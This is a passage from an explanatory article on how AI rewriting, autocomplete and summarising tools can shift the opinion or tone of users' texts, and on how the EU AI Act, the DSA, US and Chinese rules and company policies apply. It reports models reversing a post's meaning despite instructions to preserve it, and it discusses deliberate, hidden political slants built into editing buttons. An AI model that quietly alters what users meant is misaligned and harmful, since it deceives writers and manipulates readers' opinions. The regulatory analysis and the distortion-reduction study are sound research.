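Because of the exemption for minor changes, the slants that are hardest to notice are also the most likely to go unmarked. A model that turns an opponent's post into a supporter's clearly alters its meaning, but one that shifts a post's stance by 3 points and hardly changes its style may not alter it "substantially".

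Readers may learn nothing even when a text is marked. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) encourage platforms that only pass on other people's content to preserve its marks, but the Act doesn't require them to. The mark also doesn't record which way an edit shifted the text's opinion or tone.

### Telling readers

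Article 50 also requires anyone who uses AI professionally to disclose when it has generated or altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

Most people who use the polish button are exempt because the Act leaves out purely personal, non-professional use. A freelance commentator who posts about the tax for a living might have to disclose the model's help, but could perhaps avoid this by reviewing the text and taking responsibility for it. This exception makes sense for a newspaper whose editors check what it prints, but it protects readers less when writers use a polish button, because they tend to approve whatever the model gives them.

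Tsirtsis and colleagues think platforms themselves are unlikely to have this duty unless they inform the public in their own right. Google might have it if it showed Europeans political news under AI-written headlines that no person had reviewed. The duty also seems to cover CopyCop's fake news sites, because the Act applies to users abroad who direct their output at the EU, but a covert propaganda operation is unlikely to comply.

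A separate part of Article 50 requires AI systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI. The European Commission applies this to agents that manage correspondence, which should also disclose whom they are acting for. The duty doesn't cover messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent.

Under the guidelines, this duty doesn't cover autocomplete, because autocomplete doesn't interact with people in the required sense. That is reasonable for a rule meant to stop people from mistaking software for a person, but it leaves the most important problem with autocomplete unaddressed, which is that it can change its users' own opinions. Among rewording tools, autocomplete has the best evidence for this effect.

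The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission intends them to shape how national regulators enforce the rules, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

### Duties on the model's maker

Articles 53 and 55 apply to the company that made the model, which may not be the platform that offers the rewriting button. Makers of general-purpose models have to document how they trained and tested their models, and tell developers what the models can and can't do. Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether these duties include testing if a model nudges opinionated texts in one direction.

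The Act also requires makers of the most powerful models, defined partly by the amount of computation used to train them, to assess and reduce systemic risks. Tsirtsis's team doubts that slanted edits count as a systemic risk, because the Act's examples include illegal, false or discriminatory content, and a slanted post may be none of these.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models supports a broader reading. It lists harmful manipulation, including the strategic distortion of beliefs in large populations, among the systemic risks that companies should assess. The word "strategic" fits a deliberate slant better than an accidental one, but a company looking for deliberate slant could also find the accidental kind. Uuk reports that in July the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, discussed with companies how analysing a model's use can help them monitor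 it after release. For a polishing tool, that could mean comparing drafts with their rewrites.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

### Systems meant to influence elections

Annex III of the Act classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. From December 2027, developers of such a system will have to manage its risks, test it for bias and make human oversight possible.

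This category depends on what a system is intended for, so it would include a button that a platform built to win a referendum on the tax, but not an ordinary polish button. Tsirtsis and colleagues write that the Act could apply if research established that design choices like those they studied influence voting. This seems doubtful, because proof that a button had changed votes would not show that anyone had meant it to.

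### The Digital Services Act

The DSA has stricter rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must investigate and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They must also submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would count slanted edits as a systemic risk, because the edits need not be false and their effect on public debate is unproven.

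Article 34 can also be read more strictly, because it requires platforms to assess foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, including the effects of their own design and algorithms. A platform therefore can't wait for proof of harm before it looks for a risk. Tsirtsis's findings arguably make the risk foreseeable, which would oblige the platform to test its button, though not necessarily to withdraw it.

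Article 25 may fit a deliberate slant even better, though Tsirtsis's team does not discuss it. It forbids platforms to design or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, and it doesn't require significant harm. A platform could breach this rule by offering a button to improve posts that secretly changes their politics. This is the weakest part of my reading, but only because courts have yet to test it.

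Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that there is "a severe accountability gap" and that slanting users' texts is legal. They are probably right about slight, accidental slants, which none of these provisions clearly forbids, but their conclusion looks too strong for deliberate, hidden ones. They also doubt that the EU will enforce its rules while large technology companies oppose them. The EU has done so at least once, in December 2025, when it fined X 120 million euros under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data.

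### The United States and China

In the United States, the most relevant federal law is the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A platform could break this law if it promised to preserve the meaning of users' posts but deliberately slanted them. The case is clearer for review summaries that hide complaints, because they can directly affect what people buy.

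A law against political slant itself would face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects platforms' choices about which posts to show. That does not settle whether it also protects a platform that rewrites a user's post.

A 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, deals with slant more directly, but only in models that federal agencies buy. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asked for them or can easily find out about them. They can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.

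China's labelling rules go further than the EU's. Since September 2025, providers have had to add visible labels to some kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels to the files. Platforms must check for these labels, and users must declare AI-generated content they post. The rules build on an earlier regulation that explicitly covers technology for changing a text's style. But the labels show only that AI was involved, so they would not reveal a slant either.

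### What model makers promise

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to use its models for political campaigning. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should be even-handed on political subjects. One of the constitution's examples is that a person who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want substantive changes to its content.

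These policies would rule out some deliberate slants, but they can't guarantee that a model edits faithfully. The models in Tsirtsis's tests had instructions to keep the user's meaning but still reversed it in some posts. Company policies also do little to restrain people who run open models on their own servers, as CopyCop's operators very likely do.

Publishing the system prompt helps outsiders find a slant that comes from its instructions, as the audit of Grok did. It helps less when the model learned the slant in training, because the prompt may contain nothing suspicious.

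Showing each change beside the original would help writers more directly. A student who saw a grammar tool cross out "perhaps" could put it back. Marked deletions would also show which facts the tool had removed. But this protects only writers who check the changes, and even they can't detect a tool's slight average lean from its edits to one post.

Writers can also do the wording themselves. Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who used a language model little or only for information wrote essays similar in meaning to those of people who worked alone, though the model users had chosen for themselves how to use it.

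### Eighteen attempts to reduce distortion

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 ways to make models more faithful. Three were meant to reduce invented facts when models checked news, and the other 15 to make summaries keep the original's tone or cover its parts more evenly. Some only changed the prompt, for instance by telling the model to preserve the sentiment. Others summarised the text in pieces, rearranged it, or altered word probabilities as the model wrote.

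The table shows how often summaries of 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 media interviews differed in tone from their sources. The figures come from the earlier version of the study.

| Model and material | No safeguard | With a safeguard, best to worst | Methods that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, reviews | 14.9% | 18.9 to 26.6% | 0 of 15 |
| Llama 3 8B, reviews | 14.5% | 13.6 to 21.2% | 3 of 15 |
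| Phi-3 mini, reviews | 34.5% | 22.5 to 33.2% | 15 of 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, interviews | 22.1% | 20.9 to 31.2% | 1 of 15 |
| Llama 3 8B, interviews | 21.9% | 21.0 to 31.3% | 3 of 15 |
| Phi-3 mini, interviews | 26.2% | 24.9 to 34.3% | 5 of 15 |

On reviews, all 15 methods helped Phi-3 and harmed the smaller Llama, which is surprising given how different the methods are. Five different prompts also gave the smaller Llama almost the same result, between 23 and 24 percent. Something the runs with safeguards shared, such as prompt layout or summary length, may therefore have mattered more than the methods themselves.

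The simple instruction to stay neutral and preserve the sentiment was the most consistent on interviews, where it lowered the rate for all three models, but only by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. On reviews, it made both Llama models worse.

The best method for Llama 3 8B on reviews multiplied the probability of negative words by 0.3. If "awful" had a 10 percent chance of coming next, its chance fell to about 3 percent. This reduced the rate of tone changes from 14.5 to 13.6 percent, but the method itself pushes summaries toward positive language. That presumably helped because the models' most common error with reviews was to make positive ones neutral. On interviews, where the models often made negative passages neutral, the same method raised the rate from 21.9 to 24.9 percent. It also made the summaries of reviews focus more on the beginning of the text.

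The methods for countering invented facts also had mixed results. Asking models to state their confidence raised Phi-3's accuracy on recent news from 8 to 29 percent but lowered Llama 3 8B's from 21 to 19 percent. To count as accurate, a model had to judge both a true report and its false counterpart correctly.

UC San Diego reports that the final study also found that no method worked in every case, and that some made the models less reliable in other ways. The models were small and are now old, and they were summarising text rather than polishing it, so current writing tools may respond differently. A company that adds such a safeguard should test its own tool before and after, on the kinds of text its users write, because a method that corrects one model's slant can introduce a new slant in another.
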